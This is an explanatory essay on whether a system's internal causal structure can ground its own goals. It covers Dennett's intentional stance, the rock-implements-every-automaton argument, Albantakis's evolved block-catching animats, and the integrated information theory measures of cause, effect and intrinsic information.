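# Intrinsic causation: whether a system's internal mechanisms can ground its goals and representations

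## What it would mean for a goal to belong to the system itself

Intrinsic causation is the causal constraint that a system's own parts exert on its own states, as opposed to influence that enters or leaves the system. Some researchers use it to address the old question of whether a goal belongs to the system itself or only to someone's description of it. The usual test case is a thermostat. When set to 20 degrees Celsius, it turns a boiler on when the room cools and off when the room warms, and people readily say that it aims at 20 degrees. If nobody had ever described it that way, it would still switch the boiler at the same temperatures, and it is hard to name anything about the thermostat that would be missing. By contrast, most people would say that a thirsty dog wants water whether or not anyone is there to describe it that way.

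Specialists disagree even about whether a thermostat is an agent. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose artificial intelligence textbook counts simple feedback devices as agents, and Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas, who hold that a thermostat at most behaves in some ways as if it were one.

Three questions are often confused: whether describing a system in terms of goals predicts its behaviour, whether something inside the system causes that behaviour, and whether the goal has a causal basis from the system's own perspective. "Perspective" here means only what the system's own parts can make a difference to, and doesn't imply awareness. Describing a thermostat as having the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees predicts its behaviour well, and a temperature-sensitive switch inside it controls the boiler. Neither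 fact settles whether that goal has a causal basis from the thermostat's own perspective.

### Goals as a method of prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of goal talk as a predictive strategy, which he called the intentional stance. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, contrasts it with two other strategies. From the physical stance, one predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes the thing will work as designed, as people do with alarm clocks. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This strategy works on people nearly all the time, and to a limited extent on clams, apple trees and thermostats.

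Dennett saw that this threatens to let in everything. One could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. He replied that attributing beliefs to the lectern gives us no predictions we did not already have. That raises another worry, because an engineer can predict a thermostat without attributing beliefs or desires to it, and a sufficiently good physicist could do the same for a person. Dennett had written in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. Ten years later he discouraged the reading on which having beliefs depends on who is looking. He argued that an observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact. Martians who predicted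 a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics would still miss something real if they failed to notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

This is a good defence of the reality of patterns in behaviour, but it leaves largely open what happens inside the system. As Dennett insisted, one can accept the pattern in what people do and still doubt that a matching pattern of sentence-like states in the brain produces it.

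McGregor and colleagues have since shown that every system fits some description in terms of beliefs and goals. They represent a system by its policy, a complete specification of how it would respond, perhaps with some randomness, to any sequence of inputs. They then imagine an environment that receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings, together with a success signal that the system cannot observe. An observer may consistently attribute to the system the belief that it inhabits that environment and the goal of succeeding there if no other policy would give a higher probability of at least one success. For any deterministic policy, there is even an environment in which that policy is the only optimal one. Such an environment can be constructed by making any departure from the system's actual behaviour permanently rule out success, which is how the lectern can be described as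 wanting to stay where it is.

The theorem does not refute Dennett, because he required goal attributions to improve prediction, and the theorem concerns only whether they are consistent with behavior. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank one attribution above another. But the theorem does show that the fit of a goal description is not enough to separate agents from everything else, even for an observer who knows how the system would behave under every input, over any number of trials.

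Biehl and Virgo, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), ask whether a machine's internal dynamics, as well as its output, are consistent with its having beliefs and a goal. They pair a model of the machine with a decision problem in which the agent gets only indirect evidence about the state of the world. They then check whether the machine's states could encode beliefs about that hidden state, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs. This test is stricter than fitting behaviour alone, but an observer still has to supply the decision problem, and the test allows more than one problem to fit.

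### From a cause inside to a goal inside

Something inside the thermostat clearly causes its behaviour, but the philosopher Jonathan Bennett shows in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* why this is not enough to make a goal the thermostat's own. He replaces "the thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees" (Fahrenheit, or 20 Celsius) with a rule about the switch: it closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when its temperature rises to 70. This rule covers everything the device does without mentioning 68 degrees or a goal.

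The position of the thermostat's dial helps cause the device's behaviour, but the content "20 degrees" seems to depend on how somebody connected the device. Turning the dial moves both thresholds together, so one could argue that its position physically stands in for the goal. But Dennett points out that the same control mechanism, connected to other sensors and machinery, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing in the dial's effect on the switch is specific to temperature.

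A distinction drawn by the neuroscientist Larissa Albantakis has shaped much of the later work. She calls an account of a system extrinsic if it depends on an observer's categories, data or interests. Goal descriptions are extrinsic in this sense, and so are measured correlations between a system's inner states and its surroundings, because an investigator first has to decide which features of the surroundings to correlate. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) contrasts such accounts with the information contained in a system's mechanisms. A mechanism is an element, or a set of elements acting jointly, whose present state constrains both the past and the future of the system. Any goal that matters to the system must have its basis in these mechanisms: "if there is no mechanism for it, it does not matter to the system". Albantakis offers this as a requirement and does not specify what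 sort of causal structure would be enough for a goal. She also denies that the system knows about its own mechanisms, because it is only ever in one state at a time and so cannot compare that state with the alternatives.

The formal programme behind this proposal comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness developed by Giulio Tononi and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out its fourth version. The theory's causal analysis starts only from the probabilities with which a system passes from one state to another, so a reader can work through and dispute this analysis while rejecting the theory's further claim that an experience is identical with a certain causal structure.

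### A network of two elements

Two elements, A and B, are enough to introduce the tools. Each is either on or off, so the network has four possible states, and both elements update together in discrete steps. The transition table lists, for each state into which someone sets the network, the probability of each state at the next step. For two elements it is a grid of four rows by four columns. When the elements are deterministic, each row holds a single 1 and three 0s, and it is shorter just to write down the state that follows. Here are four different networks in that shorter form, with A's state given first:

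| State imposed | Each element copies the other | Each copies itself | Each computes AND | Each is always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | off, off | off, off | off, off | on, on |
| off, on | on, off | off, on | off, off | on, on |
| on, off | off, on | on, off | off, off | on, on |
| on, on | on, on | on, on | on, on | on, on |

Noise changes the entries but not the idea. If each element independently copies the other correctly nine times in ten, then from "on, off" the network moves to "off, on" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, to "on, on" and "off, off" with probability 0.09 each, and stays as it is with probability 0.01. Albantakis and colleagues assume more generally that, given the present state of the whole, the elements update independently, so the probability of a next state is the product of the probabilities for its elements.

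Intervening on a network means imposing chosen values on its elements and recording what follows, written in the theory's papers as p(next state | do(present state)). This differs from observing the network, which only records the states it happens to pass through. If the network whose elements copy each other starts with both on, it stays that way, and an observer will see A and B always agree. If it starts with A on and B off, it alternates forever between "on, off" and "off, on", and A and B never agree. The correlation reverses even though the mechanism is the same. A correlation can also appear when neither element influences the other. If one outside signal drives both A and B, they will match at every step, yet switching A by hand will do nothing to B.

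For this reason, the analysis sets the network to every possible state with equal weight, regardless of which states it tends to visit when left alone. Albantakis warns that the statistics of a freely running network can hide or exaggerate what a single mechanism does. Weighting all states equally removes that distortion. In the mutual-copying network, it shows that B's next state always equals A's present state, no matter which run was observed.

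### Transitions that never happened

The bottom row of the table is identical for all four networks. Someone who saw only that both elements were on and stayed on could not tell whether the elements copy each other, copy their own states, compute AND, or are stuck on. Albantakis made the same point about a single gate in an exchange with readers of her essay. An AND gate switches on if and only if both its inputs were on, but seeing a gate switch on after two "on" inputs does not establish that it computes AND, since an OR gate would have done the same. One has to know what it would have done with the other inputs. A claim about what a mechanism does is therefore partly a claim about transitions that may never happen.

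A well-known argument shows what goes wrong when we leave those transitions out. Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a finite list of states and rules for passing between them. Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the reasoning in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that should run through the states ABABABA. The rock is never in the same total physical state twice, so we can divide its history into seven distinct stages. Let "A" stand for stages one, three, five and seven, and "B" for stages two, four and six. Under that labelling the rock has gone through ABABABA, and a similar labelling would work for any other automaton.

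Chalmers objects that the rock mirrors only one run of the automaton. A real implementation must make the right transition whenever it is in a given state, even if conditions had been slightly different, and it must have the right transitions for states that never come up. But Chalmers also shows that these requirements are not enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably passes through a fixed sequence of states, and a dial, a part that stays at whatever setting it has. We can match the actual run to clock states at the dial's first setting, then match automaton states that did not come up in that run to clock states at the second setting, and continue with further settings until every automaton state is matched. Every required "if it were in this state, it would move to that one" is then true, so the system implements every automaton that takes no input. Adding inputs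 helps only in part. A device that always outputs zero, if it also contains a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, counts as implementing a program that tests numbers for primality and then outputs zero regardless of the result.

Chalmers rules out these cases by requiring the state to have separate parts. Each component of the automaton's state must correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the physical transitions must match the automaton's for every combination of component states. One can switch A without changing B in the two-element network, but a clock whose third position is labelled "A on, B off" has no separate A to switch. A transition table over elements that one can set separately meets much the same requirement, so it is a better starting point than a labelled history.

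Chalmers conceded that his definition still admits a kind of system it ought to exclude, one in which every component records the whole previous state. With three components, such a system would have to triple in size at each step, growing by a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ in a hundred steps, so none will ever exist. He also mentions Tim Maudlin's puzzle about whether blocking a connection can change what a system experiences if the connection would have mattered only in circumstances that never arise. The same question applies to goals, and it is at least odd to think that cutting an idle wire could take a goal away.

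Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, takes the same side but defends only the weaker claim that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run on a given input. He concludes that no functional account can explain experience. Chalmers had already granted that the rock mirrors a trace. Whether experience needs more than a trace is a dispute about consciousness, but what makes a causal rule the rule it is plainly involves more than a trace. Otherwise an AND gate would be no different from an element jammed on.

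### Networks with and without loops

The transition table also shows which elements can affect which. In a feedforward network, influence runs only from inputs towards outputs. If A copies an outside sensor and B copies A, switching A changes B at the next step, but switching B never changes A. In a recurrent network, elements influence themselves or each other through loops, as when A and B copy each other. Albantakis argues that a purely feedforward network always has at least one part that the rest does not constrain, and that the network is therefore not one unified system from its own perspective, however an observer groups its elements. Integrated information, the theory's measure of this unity, is then zero.

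The difference may not show in outward behaviour. A loop can hold a signal indefinitely, while a chain of elements that each copy the one before holds it for as many steps as the chain is long, so a long enough chain can replace the loop in a task of limited duration. Albantakis accepts that a feedforward network with enough elements and updates could in principle solve any task. Two devices could therefore fit exactly the same description in terms of goals, even though only one of them has parts that constrain each other.

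The thermostat falls on the less obvious side of this line because its switch forms a loop of one element. Between 66 and 70 degrees, the switch stays as it was under Bennett's rule, so its present position determines its next one. The thermostat's most conspicuous loop runs through the room, from boiler to air to sensor, and so lies mostly outside the device.

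## Two evolved agents that behave alike but are built differently

Comparing two agents that do the same job equally well, one with loops between its internal elements and one without, helps show what the loops add. Artificial evolution can produce such pairs because selecting only for performance leaves the wiring free to vary. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) evolved simulated agents called animats, each controlled by a network of at most eight on-off elements. Albantakis based the argument of *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) on two of these networks.

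### The block-catching task

Each animat sits at the bottom of a grid 16 units wide and 36 units high. Blocks fall one at a time, dropping one unit per step and drifting one unit sideways, always in the same direction. A block that leaves the grid on one side reappears on the other. The animat is three units wide and can stay put or move one unit left or right at each step. It has a sensor at each end and a blind spot between them. A sensor is on whenever part of a block is directly above it, at any height. The block reaches the bottom after 36 steps and counts as caught if any part of it overlaps the animat. In the simplest task, the animat must catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3.

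Even this takes some memory, because no single reading shows which way a block is drifting. The network has to combine readings from at least two steps to detect the direction. A single reading with both sensors on is enough to identify a large block, since only blocks of size 3 or more can cover both sensors at once.

The network has two sensors, up to four hidden elements and two motors. Sensors receive nothing from the rest of the network and motors send nothing to it, so only hidden elements can form loops. Every element is deterministic, meaning its inputs determine whether it will be on at the next step. The animat's genome, a string of numbers, encodes the connections and the rules.

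Evolution started from 100 animats with no connections. In each generation, every animat faced 128 blocks, and its fitness was the share it handled correctly. An animat that never moves scores a little under half, because some small blocks land on it and most large ones miss. The program then drew the next 100 animats at random, weighting each by 1.02 raised to the number of blocks it had handled correctly, so it picked a perfect animat about four times as often as a motionless one. The selection rule did not refer to loops or integrated information. Random mutations changed single numbers in the genomes and deleted or duplicated longer stretches. The researchers ran 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations each and traced one line of descent back through each population.

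### Thirteen perfect scores

In the simplest task, 13 of the 50 lines ended with perfect fitness. Six had an integrated core, a set of hidden elements that constrain each other through loops, and seven had none. With or without a core, perfect fitness seems to need at least two hidden elements, since the best animat with one handled only 118 of the 128 blocks.

Albantakis's essay describes the animat without a core as having only feedforward connections between its elements. This description leaves out connections from an element to itself. In the original study, all seven lines without a core evolved the same wiring, in which two hidden elements each have a connection to themselves that supplies memory. Albantakis and colleagues still give these networks an integrated information of zero, because their measure works by cutting a system into parts and a single element cannot be cut. A thermostat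 whose only internal loop is its switch's connection to itself would also score zero.

A line could gain a core and lose it again. One that ended without a core had one at generation 9,216, when its fitness rose, but had lost it by generation 13,824, when its fitness jumped again. Another line had a single mechanism and no core for more than 40,000 generations, and its fitness reached 87.5% in that time. It then formed a core, and its fitness was perfect by the next check, 512 generations later.

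The researchers also evolved animats in three other tasks:

| Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final fitness | Lines perfect at the end (of 50) | Best fitness without a core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 13 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 22 | 100% |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0 | 96.1% |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0 | 89.8% |

Integrated cores became more common as the tasks demanded more memory. When the animats had to catch size 1 and avoid size 2, they could not tell the blocks apart from a single reading, and 16 of the 22 perfect lines had a core. The task with sizes 3 to 6 required combining information over at least three steps. The best animat in that task handled 125 of 128 blocks correctly, and all eight lines with fitness above 90% had a core. On average, integrated information was higher in this task than in the simplest one, even though fitness was lower.

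Fitness and integration were weakly linked in the simplest task. The rank correlation between them over a line's history, which would be 1 if they always rose together and 0 if they were unrelated, averaged 0.11 there and 0.50 in the hardest task. Albantakis later explained to readers that a direct connection from a sensor to a motor can raise fitness without any integration, and that the simulation doesn't penalize having more integration than a task needs. The 2014 study also leaves open whether four hidden elements without a core could solve the hardest task, because fifty runs show what evolution tends to find under these limits, which may not be all that is possible.

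### From equal fitness to different systems

The argument of the essay can be put in four steps:

1. Both animats have perfect fitness, so "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" fits both equally well.
2. In one animat, some elements constrain each other and form a unified system. In the other, no set of elements does.
3. A goal can matter to a system only if there is a unified system for it to matter to.
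4. Therefore, the fit of a goal description does not settle whether there is a system for which the goal could matter.

Animats with equal fitness can behave differently. Across all generations of the simplest task, perfect animats with a core showed 332 different patterns of behaviour, and perfect animats without one showed 44. But the argument doesn't depend on identical movements, because the goal description concerns only which blocks the animat catches. Identical behaviour would be needed for the stronger claim that no observation of behaviour could settle the matter. Albantakis and colleagues supply that premise in their later statement of integrated information theory, where they write that a feedforward system can reproduce the input-output behaviour of any recurrent system that runs in discrete steps.

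Behaviour can still be good evidence of a core. Suppose an observer knows that an animat has at most four hidden elements and sees it score above 90% in the hardest task. All eight such lines had a core, so the observer should expect this animat to have one. Without the limit on size, the same score would be much weaker evidence.

The claim that only one animat contains a unified system depends partly on the rule that a single element's loop to itself doesn't count as integration. If it did count, the animat without a core would contain two single-element systems instead of none. Even in the other animat, the unified system is only part of the whole. Influence runs only one way through sensors and motors, so no set that includes either can be integrated. In the essay's example, the integrated system consists of just the two hidden elements. So if catching blocks could matter to anything here,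 it would matter to the system those two elements form, not to the whole animat.

The philosophical argument depends mostly on the claim that a goal needs a unified system to matter to, which the experiment does not test. A follower of Dennett could accept everything about the wiring and reply that both animats have the goal to the same modest degree, because the goal description predicts the behavior of both equally well. Someone who thinks that goals come from a history of selection could say the same, since the same rule selected both. Replying to readers, Larissa Albantakis concluded instead that selection for one clear-cut task does not necessarily produce agents with intrinsic goals. However, the animats show this only if one already accepts that a goal needs a unified system.

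She accepts it because, without mutual constraint, any border around a group of elements is arbitrary, so nothing in the network determines what could own the goal. One could object that the selection program copies or discards each animat as a whole, which gives the animat a border that does not depend on an observer. Albantakis could answer that the program imposes this border, whereas she is looking for one that the elements create through their effects on each other. The disagreement is then about whether the owner of a goal needs that kind of border.

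Even if the argument succeeds, it does not give the recurrent animat a goal of its own. Its core has at most three mechanisms: each of the two elements, and the pair together if it constrains the system in a way that the elements don't separately. Albantakis suggests that such mechanisms could at best specify that something is probably one way and not another, or that two things are the same or different. That is far too little to specify the difference between small and large blocks, let alone a preference about them. She writes that it is "still a long way" from the animats to agents with intrinsic goals. Such goals would take an enormous number of mechanisms, she says, and the kind of causal structure they require remains to be determined. On her account, an agent needs a core to have a goal of its own, which rules out the animat without one, but having a core is only a first requirement.

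### Why loops pay when elements are few

A feedforward network with enough elements could solve any of these tasks, but evolution favoured integrated networks in the harder ones because each network had at most four hidden elements. A chain that stores past readings from two sensors needs two elements for each past time step, so four hidden elements can store two past readings from each sensor, with none left for anything else. A network with loops can keep a running summary, for example that the block is moving right, and update it as new readings arrive. An element with a loop to itself can also hold a simple summary, which is why two of them are enough for the simplest task. But only loops between elements allow each element's next state to depend on what the other has stored.

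Combinations of elements can also be mechanisms, so a network can have more mechanisms than elements. Four hidden elements allow up to 15 mechanisms, because they can act singly or in 11 possible combinations. The best network in the hardest task had three hidden elements, and in one representative state Albantakis and colleagues found five mechanisms: the three elements and two pairs. When both elements of one pair were on, the core's next state had to be the one that switches on the right motor. An observer could read this as "keep going right", although the constraint itself is only about the three elements.

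This spare capacity may help when the task changes. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) added blocks of new sizes to a task that animats had already adapted to perfectly. When the new blocks were consistent with the old rule, animats with integrated networks lost less fitness at first, recovered faster and were still ahead 30,000 generations later. The study also tested blocks that were neutral to the old rule or reversed it, but it reports the advantage only for consistent blocks, so it does not show that integrated networks cope better with change in general.

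### Whether the complexity leaks in from outside

A reader who signed as Simon raised another worry in the public discussion of the essay. His references to the Santa Fe Institute and to his own contest essay on memory identify him as Simon DeDeo, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute. He wrote that if integrated information rises as the environment becomes more interesting, the network could simply be mirroring the complexity around it. He proposed letting animats play a very simple game against each other, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. This game is known to produce complicated behaviour from minimal rules. If highly integrated networks evolved, their complexity could not have come from the rules.

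Albantakis replied that other researchers had evolved animats to play such games, but her group had not yet measured integrated information in those settings. She expected the result to depend on whether a game requires memory. Games that an animat can win by responding only to its current inputs would, she thought, produce mostly feedforward networks. DeDeo (2017) also emphasizes memory, arguing in *Origin Gaps and the Eternal Sunshine of the Second-Order Pendulum* that the kind of goals and meaning people care about depend on self-reference, which requires memory.

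The 2014 study already contained evidence against the simplest version of the leak. It repeated the easiest task with one of the two sensors switched off. The blocks and their movements stayed the same, but the network received less information about them, so an animat now needed memory to tell small blocks from large ones. Integration rose to about its level in the hardest task. It also rose when one motor was disabled instead and both sensors were left unchanged. Making the sensors slightly unreliable produced no such increase on average. When fitness and memory demands were similar, animats that had to distinguish four block sizes evolved only slightly more integration than animats that had to distinguish two.

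These results favour Albantakis's explanation, but integration still depends on the environment, because how much memory an animat needs depends on how its sensors and motors fit the task. DeDeo's experiment would test whether integration can evolve without a designer first building a complicated task. The environment would still matter, because animats that play against each other are part of each other's surroundings, which become more complicated as the players do. The argument from equal fitness doesn't depend on why the loops evolved, since the transition table describes how the elements constrain each other now.

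## How a present state constrains the system's own past and future

A transition table shows which elements constrain which, but not how strongly. A mechanism's present state makes some past and future states of the system more probable and others less. Integrated information theory measures the strength of this constraint by how far these probabilities lie from those that would hold if the mechanism could be in any state. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, describe the result as "differences that make a difference" within a system. Later versions of the theory keep the comparison but change the calculation, and the latest change reverses the result for the simplest systems.

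### Cause information and effect information

In the version that Albantakis used for the animats, the comparison runs in both directions of time:

cause information = D( p(past state | present state of the mechanism), p(past state) )

effect information = D( p(future state | present state of the mechanism), p(future state) )

D is a distance between two probability distributions. One example is the two-element network in which A and B each compute AND from both elements, with A alone as the mechanism. If A is on now, both elements must have been on one step ago. If A is off, the other three past states each have probability 1/3. If A's state is unspecified, all four past states each have probability 1/4.

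A's present state constrains the system's future in a similar way. If A is off, both elements will be off at the next step. If A is on, each element will be on with probability 1/2, because the outcome then depends on B, which could be in either state. If A could also be in either state, that probability falls to 1/4.

D here is the earth mover's distance, as *Integrated Information and State Differentiation* (2016) sets out. It is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The distance between two states is the number of elements in which they differ. When A is on, a quarter of the probability must move to "on, on" from each of the other three states, one of which is two elements away, so the cause information is 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. When A is off, the cause information is only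 1/3, because three of the four past states are still possible. The effect information is 1/2 in both cases.

The mechanism's cause-effect information is the smaller of the two values, since a mechanism by definition constrains both the past and the future. It is 1/2 when A is on and 1/3 when A is off. Albantakis points out that an element whose state carries no information about its inputs would only be a source of noise entering the system. An element that affects nothing else makes no difference to the system.

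### One state at a time

Albantakis and colleagues later replaced the earth mover's distance with a measure that Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues had derived from a thought experiment in *A measure for intrinsic information* (2020). A person in a sealed room reads symbols off a screen and passes them on with a keyboard. In one version, a single noise-free wire feeds the screen, which shows a dot or a dash and is always right. In another, eight wires feed the screen, which can show 256 characters, but seven of the wires carry only noise, so the character is right one time in 128.

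An engineer who could see both ends of the channel would rate the two versions equally, because a suitable code would recover the signal from the one good wire. A standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also gives 1 bit for each. But the person in the room cannot agree on a code with the sender or tell the good wire from the bad ones. Barbosa and colleagues argue that a neuron in a network is in the same position, so a measure of the information available to it from its inputs should be far lower for the noisy channel than for the clean one.

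Their measure is called the intrinsic difference. For a constrained distribution p and an unconstrained distribution q, it is

ID(p, q) = the maximum over states of p × log₂(p/q).

The logarithm, called informativeness, measures how much more probable the state is than it would be by chance. The factor p in front, called selectivity, is the state's actual probability. The single clean wire gets 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1, while the noisy eight-wire channel gets 1/128 × log₂(2), or about 0.008. Barbosa and colleagues call the unit an intrinsic bit, or ibit, because the values are not comparable with ordinary bits.

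This is provably the only measure, apart from the choice of unit, with three properties. It is zero only when p and q are the same. It depends on the single state with the highest value instead of averaging over all states. And it is additive when noise-free parts join the channel, but shrinks when pure noise joins. The last property largely determines the formula. If one state is certain, additivity requires a logarithm. Adding a random part with m states divides both p and q by m, which leaves their ratio, and so the logarithm, unchanged. Multiplying the logarithm by p makes the total shrink by a factor of m.

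A larger repertoire of states raises the value only up to a point. If each wire is correct about 88% of the time, the value rises from 0.72 ibits for one wire to 2.41 for eight, then falls to 1.77 for sixteen. More wires make a correct symbol more informative, but also make the whole symbol less likely to be correct.

For a system's effect on itself, p is the probability of a particular next state given the present one, and q is the average probability of that next state over all possible present states, weighted equally. For the cause of the present state, the logarithm compares the probability of the present state given a particular past state with its average probability across past states. The logarithm is multiplied by the probability of that past state given the present one, calculated with Bayes' rule.

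The four networks in the earlier table all stay at "on, on", but the present state doesn't constrain the future equally in all of them. For the networks that copy each other, copy themselves or compute AND, only one of the four present states leads to "on, on", so q is 1/4 and the effect value is log₂(4) = 2 ibits. For the network that is always on, every present state leads there, so q is 1 and the effect value is 0. The AND network's state constrains much less when both elements are off, because three of the four states lead to "off, off". The effect value is then about 0.42 ibits and the cause value about 0.14.

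Noise sharply lowers this measure. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) analysed four deterministic elements that had 4 ibits in each direction. When they made one element go to its usual next state only 60% of the time, both values fell to 1.95. The logarithm falls only from 4 to about 3.3, but multiplying it by 0.6 causes most of the drop.

Lopez and Montemayor (2025), in *The Integrated Information Theory needs attention*, object that the theory never defines information independently. It explains integrated information as a difference between the information in a whole and in its parts, which they find close to circular. The objection has some merit as a criticism of the theory's wording, but not of the calculation, which needs only the transition table. The table cannot show whether the resulting number describes anything from the system's own perspective.

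### A system that has to supply its own alternatives

Up to this point, a deterministic system could do as well as any system could. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi argue that this was a mistake in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025 preprint, published in *Entropy* in April 2026). They consider a single unit that copies its own state perfectly. An experimenter can switch it on or off, see that it stays that way, and conclude that it copies its state. But if nobody interferes with a unit that is on, it was on before and will be on afterwards. Mayner and colleagues conclude that the unit has no alternatives from its own perspective and so cannot make a difference to itself.

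Mayner and colleagues therefore split the measure in two. Specification is the old quantity, p × log₂(p/q), which measures how strongly the present state favours one particular next state. Differentiation, which is new, is the intrinsic difference between a distribution in which that next state is certain and the system's actual distribution. It works out as 1 × log₂(1/p), or −log₂ p, so it is zero when the next state is certain and grows as other states become more likely. The system's intrinsic information is the smaller of the two, because they hold that nothing exists more than the least it exists. For the same reason, they take the smaller of the results for causes and effects.

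Their simplest example is a unit that stays in the same state with probability p and switches with probability 1 − p, where p is at least one half. Causes and effects give identical results because the unit treats on and off alike. The chance level q is 1/2, so specification is p × log₂(2p):

| Probability of staying in the same state | Specification | Differentiation | Intrinsic information |
|---|---|---|---|
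| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a unit keeps its state with probability 0.5, its present state makes no difference to its next one, and if the probability is 1, its present state fully determines the next. Both cases score zero, and the highest score is where the two curves cross. A unit that keeps its state nine times in ten scores slightly lower than one that keeps it six times in ten, although its present state predicts the next one far better.

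Between its two thresholds, the thermostat's switch copies its own state perfectly. The fourth version of the theory treats a single unit as an indivisible whole, which would give the switch 1 ibit. The revision gives it zero, as it does any deterministic network, including those of the animats.

Larger systems can have more intrinsic information even when their next state is less certain. Mayner and colleagues consider a system that enters one favoured next state with probability p and spreads the remaining probability evenly over all the others. As the number of elements grows, the value of p that maximises intrinsic information falls, and the maximum rises. For six elements, their formulas give a best p of about 0.34 and an effect value of about 1.54 ibits. The favoured state occurs only about a third of the time, but it is still about 33 times as likely as each of the other 63 states.

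### Who chooses the alternatives

Specification still depends on q, which averages over every state the system could be in, with equal weight. For the two elements that copy each other, equal weighting gives 2 ibits. An observer who instead took q from the run in which both elements stay on forever would set it to 1 and find no constraint.

Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, use the observed distribution instead, largely for practical reasons, since it suits recordings of continuous quantities. They accept that this changes what they are measuring, in their terms, from mechanism to dynamics. The measure shows which states tend to come before the present one, not which states could have caused it.

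Albantakis and colleagues reject weighting states by how often the system visited them, because those frequencies depend on when and where somebody watched it. Some of the theory's critics agree, including Barrett and Mediano (2019), who say in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that equal weighting is the only option for the past state, as anything else would depend on arbitrary information that an observer holds. The objection that equal weighting is an observer's choice is therefore not enough, since the alternatives depend on an observer even more.

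One could still ask whose ignorance equal weighting expresses. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) describes it as the theory's way of modelling an absence of information, and when information is missing, there is normally somebody who lacks it. The theory's defenders can reply that equal weighting describes an intervention in which someone feeds random signals into the elements. The outcome of that experiment would not depend on what anybody knows.

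A harder problem is that states can only be given equal weight after someone has listed them. Suppose a lamp stays on once it is on and stays off once it is off, but flickers at random between dim and bright while it is on. If its states are listed as on and off, the lamp is a perfect copying unit, with a specification of 1 and a differentiation of 0. If they are listed as off, dim and bright, and the lamp is now dim, the probability that it will be dim next is 1/2, against a chance level of 1/3. Specification is then about 0.29 and differentiation is 1, so the intrinsic information rises from 0 to about 0.29 even though the lamp itself hasn't changed.

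The theory's answer is to select whichever way of dividing up space, time and states gives the highest integrated information, rather than leave the list to the observer. On these numbers it would select the three-state list, although under the measure used before the revision it would have selected the two-state one. The rule is not arbitrary in the way a free choice would be. But according to Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, nobody has shown how to carry out the search for a real physical system.

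They also raise two difficulties that more computing power would not remove. First, equal weighting is undefined for a continuous quantity without fixed limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane, and it is uncertain whether the values stay finite as the quantity is divided into ever finer steps. Second, the transition table assumes that the present state alone fixes the probabilities of the next, but under the descriptions researchers normally use for brains, earlier states matter too. Giving equal weight to entire histories doesn't always help, because for some processes, such as a random walk, the result doesn't converge as the histories get longer.

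These objections concern the theory as an account of real systems, and they don't affect the small networks, because the designers of those networks fixed the elements, states and time steps in advance. But for an animat, this means the list of alternatives came from outside the system.

### Whether a deterministic unit has alternatives

The revision depends on the claim that a perfect copying unit has no alternatives of its own. Left alone, such a unit will indeed never be in its other state. But "making a difference" usually means that a different present state would have led to a different next state. A perfect copying unit passes that test better than any noisy one, since it is on next because it is on now, and would have been off next had it been off now. Differentiation instead measures how many next states are possible from a given present state. At p = 0.744 two are possible, but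 the unit's present state doesn't determine which one occurs on a given step.

This makes the two halves of the measure conflict. Specification compares the unit's present state with another state, which only an experimenter could produce in a perfect copying unit. It is hard to see why that state should count towards q if it is not an alternative for the unit, but if it does count, then the perfect copying unit had an alternative.

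The best defence of Mayner and colleagues is probably that noise removes the need for an experimenter, but this does not support the formula they chose. A unit that sometimes switches will visit both states by itself, so its own behaviour provides the comparison between on and off. But differentiation is almost zero for a unit that switches once in a million steps, which also visits both states eventually, and exactly zero for a unit that switches at every step, which visits both constantly without any noise.

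In her essay on the animats, Albantakis took the opposite view of determinism. She wrote that a system can be causally autonomous whether it is deterministic or probabilistic, to the extent that its elements constrain each other. The revision therefore adds a condition that her argument about the animats did not need, rather than only stating an old requirement precisely.

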